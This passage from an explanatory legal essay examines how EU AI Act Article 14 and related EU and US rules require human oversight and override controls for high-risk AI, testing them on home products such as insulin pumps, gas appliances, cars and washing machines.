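The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, requires high-risk AI to have a design that lets people oversee it effectively while it is in use. The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults
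- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The fourth item lists several abilities joined by "or". A user disregards advice by not acting on it, overrides an action by replacing it, and reverses an action by undoing it, which is impossible once a pump has delivered insulin. Because the list also includes deciding not to use the system at all, a manufacturer could argue that an off switch is enough. The article doesn't settle whether that would be "appropriate" for a device that is nearly always right.

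The words "safe state" in the fifth item may matter more than the stop button, because stopping a system can leave it unsafe. On Flight 302, the cutout switches stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser in a position that the pilots could not correct. A gas boiler is safe when it is off, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is not, and a person whose insulin pump stops needs another source of insulin within hours.

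Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but it covers only over-reliance. It is meant to help users reject wrong outputs (raising h in the override test) and has no matching provision on users overriding correct ones (f).

Awareness of the bias is also a fairly weak remedy, since teaching Skitka's students about it reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A hospital that gives its staff too little time to check each recommendation will encourage them to accept it, even if the manufacturer has warned them about the bias. The paper also discusses how hard the awareness requirement is to enforce. An inspector can confirm that the manual contains a warning, but not that users remember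 it while using the device.

For most systems, Article 14 gives people the ability to check an output but does not require anyone to do so. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border control.

### A user with nobody to assign oversight

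The abilities in Article 14 belong to the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned", and the deployer assigns that oversight. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) describes the deployer as generally the organisation that uses the technology. The Act's definition excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A woman who uses an insulin pump at home is therefore not a deployer, and nobody has to assign her to oversee it or check that she can.

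Read literally, the list of abilities would then protect nobody in a private home. That can't be the intention, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that consumer products can be high-risk. A more sensible reading starts from the article's opening paragraph, which requires that people can oversee the system effectively and does not mention a deployer. Providers may meet this duty with features built into the system, measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. A hospital can tell a second nurse to check each dose, but only built-in features can work at home, so a pump for home use has to display the evidence and offer the override itself.

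Who counts as the deployer is less clear when a clinic prescribes the pump. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), the Commission's guidelines on transparency, published in November 2026, define a deployer as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how people actually use it. The clinic makes much of the decision to deploy the pump, but the patient controls most of its daily use.

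Under EU medical device law, a device for lay people must, where appropriate, include a way for the user to verify that it will perform as intended, and must warn them if it has failed to give a valid result. These rules apply whether or not the device uses AI. For someone who doubts a glucose reading of 65, a way to verify it is more useful than a general awareness of automation bias.

### Testing four products

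Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, AI in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of a product, or itself a product, covered by the laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it before sale. An AI system counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent harm, or if its failure would endanger people or property.

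| Product | Is the AI a safety component? | Does the product need third-party assessment? | Will Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machine that chooses a programme | Usually not | Not for its safety | No |
| Gas appliance with AI that controls combustion | Yes, if a failure could cause fire, explosion or carbon monoxide | Yes | Yes |
| Insulin system that uses AI to set doses | Yes, or it is itself the product | Yes | Yes |
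| Car with AI that steers or brakes | Yes | Yes, through vehicle approval | Not directly |

The Commission expects most AI in washing machines, refrigerators and thermostats to fall outside the definition of a safety component, because a failure would cause inconvenience or discomfort. It evidently does not count minor property damage, such as a shrunken jumper. Exceptions are possible, such as a child lock or a thermostat whose failure could endanger somebody's health.

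More home appliances fall outside the AI Act's override requirements because they do not need third-party assessment. The EU's radio equipment law covers connected washing machines, for example, and lets manufacturers assess the safety of their own products. An oven with a food-recognition camera would probably be exempt for the same reason, even if its AI could start heating with a plastic tray inside. The AI Act therefore lets the manufacturer decide whether owners can easily correct such an oven.

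Gas appliances need an independent assessment, so Article 14 covers the AI in them if it is a safety component. An ordinary hob has a device that closes the gas valve when the flame goes out. This device follows a simple physical rule and is not AI, so Article 14 does not cover it. The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety purpose, but the AI still counts as a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide.

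Article 14 almost certainly does not require a button that keeps gas flowing after the appliance has detected that the flame is out. An unnecessary shut-off leaves the household without hot water, while a wrong override could cause an explosion. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" lets the manufacturer provide a stop control without also providing a way to override the shut-off.

An automated insulin system is the clearest example of a high-risk product used at home, since EU law puts closed-loop systems that measure and dose in its highest class of medical device. But the AI Act covers only AI, and the dose calculators in most pumps use a fixed formula, so a calculator could recommend a dangerous dose and still be outside Article 14. Control programs that adapt some of their parameters to the user are harder to classify.

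AI for lane assistance in a car can be a safety component because unexpected steering could cause a collision. However, only a few provisions of the AI Act apply to vehicles, because vehicle law is listed in Section B of Annex I. EU lawmakers must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write new vehicle rules. For now, a driver's right to override comes from specific vehicle rules, such as those on speed assistance.

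### What the Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also postponed the rules for the separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III, which includes recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The delay was partly due to late technical standards. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to an updated edition of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). No harmonised standard yet specifies what kind of override satisfies Article 14.

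Older designs may stay outside the rules for much longer. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act covers a system already on the market before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and this test applies to each type and model. A company that sells the first unit of a new pump in July 2028 can keep selling identical pumps for years without meeting Article 14.

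The Omnibus also moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, where the Act's requirements apply directly, to Section B. AI in machinery can still be high-risk, but the detailed duties will come through machinery law. The Commission must add matching health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including ones that reflect Article 14, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP concludes that machinery makers will in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. If the Commission meets the deadline, the change will therefore affect which law imposes the override duty more than what the duty requires.

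The Omnibus left medical devices in Section A. The Commission has proposed moving them to Section B too, which DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) welcomes on behalf of the technology industry. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit individual requirements, including Article 14, where a product's own law already protects people equally well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify these cases, which might include the medical device rules on lay users.

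### Machines that change their own behaviour

The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027, well before the new AI requirements. It sets rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", whose control logic can change through learning. Such a machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space. It must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to maintain its inherent safety.

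A robot lawnmower that learns the layout of a garden may begin to treat a path as lawn. Keeping the mower within its permitted area limits the damage, and correcting it should remove what it learned wrongly. The rule does not specify who must be able to make the correction. The owner might do it from an app, or the manufacturer might send an update, but an update would not help someone whose mower is already heading for the path.

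The duty to allow correction also covers only safety, so a mower can keep missing a strip of grass without breaking the rule. The regulation excludes household appliances covered by other EU electrical laws, so it does not apply to washing machines or ovens that learn. Their owners may still have to choose between keeping what the model learned wrongly and resetting everything, as residents did with the corrupted heating app.

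### Whether an override shifts the blame

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, giving users an override does not automatically make them responsible for whatever happens next. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not negligent.

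A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale and its reasonably foreseeable use, which according to the directive's recitals includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration. They must also consider whether a device meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. A warning in the manual cannot by itself make a defective product safe, and the manufacturer cannot exclude its liability by contract.

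If the injured person was also at fault, a court may reduce or refuse compensation. Fault remains largely a matter for national law, and both sides can rely on the same act. Suppose a pump user feels thirsty and unwell but accepts a dose based on a falsely low glucose reading. Her lawyer can argue that trusting the display was foreseeable, so a safe pump would have prompted a blood test. The manufacturer can argue that she ignored her symptoms and an override that took one press. Because symptoms are poor evidence of glucose levels, her failure to override should not count heavily against her.

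If the user's mistake injures somebody else, however, it does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, although the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the user. In the Key Largo crash case, the Florida jury held Tesla 33% responsible, and Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $42.6 million, which implies a total of about $129 million. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer whose car a court found defective would owe the victims that whole amount, even if the driver had overridden the cruise control. Tesla's total of $243 million would still have been higher because it included punitive damages, which the directive does not provide for.

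The directive also gives the safety rules on overrides more force. If a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer rebuts this. A pump that lacked an override required by Article 14 could fall under this presumption. Injured people can also ask courts to order disclosure of evidence, which could include the device's log of recommendations and overrides.

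### US rules for clinicians and for patients

In the EU, a system classed as high-risk must let people overrule it. In the United States, by contrast, software that helps health professionals make decisions can be exempt from regulation as a medical device, partly because a professional can overrule it. Congress created this exemption in 2016. Among other conditions, the software must let professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software's advice.

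The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. In the 2022 version, it treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a regulated device and preferred a list of options, partly because a single answer may encourage automation bias. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

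This change is reasonable for a narrow set of cases, since adding unsuitable treatments to a list would not improve a doctor's judgement. But the developer is the first to decide that only one option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees only that option gets no cue to look for another.

The guidance still treats over-reliance as a concern, especially in urgent decisions, when a clinician may have no time to review the reasons. To support independent review, FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the data behind the software, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it performed in testing. The software should also point out missing or unusual patient information. These details could help a careful doctor, but a doctor who is able to review a recommendation may still review it poorly. The AI adviser's wrong advice misled some of the pathologists even though they also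 saw explanations.

The exemption does not cover software that advises patients or their carers. Congress wrote it for health professionals, who can compare a recommendation with their training, an examination and clinical guidelines. Patients often can't make that comparison, so FDA regulates the software they use unless another policy exempts it. FDA can then review how ordinary users handle the software before it goes on sale.

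The boundary depends on the user's profession, not their skill. Someone who has used an insulin pump for 11 years may judge a dose better than a doctor who seldom treats diabetes. Still, a regulator could hardly write a rule that accounts for each patient's experience, and people diagnosed last week will also use a dose calculator made for patients.

### Does a duty to allow overrides make people safer?

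The main criticism of these laws is that they assume people will use an override well. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a critic who says too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person is watching it. After reviewing 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, the legal scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable while moving responsibility onto the systems' operators.

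The experiments support part of this criticism, since Skitka's students did barely better by supervising the panel than they would have by always obeying it. If a device is nearly always right, a law that requires an override could, in principle, make its users less safe.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not make the user the main safeguard. Other articles require providers to reduce risks through design and to make their systems accurate, and human oversight is aimed particularly at the risks that remain. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires emergency stops to back up other protective measures, not replace them. Article 14 also allows a provider to restrict an override where people would probably misuse it, as with the gas shut-off.

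Removing overrides has its own costs, because users who cannot correct a device may turn to workarounds, as pump users do with fake carbohydrates.

The reply works only if regulators take the word "effectively" seriously. Green proposed requiring agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it, and manufacturers could do something similar. A pump maker could give representative users a mixture of right and wrong recommendations, at a realistic error rate, and count how often they overrule each kind. Without such a test, a manufacturer can show that the override button works but not that people press it at the right time. Article 14 does not expressly require one, but the bodies now writing the standards could include it.
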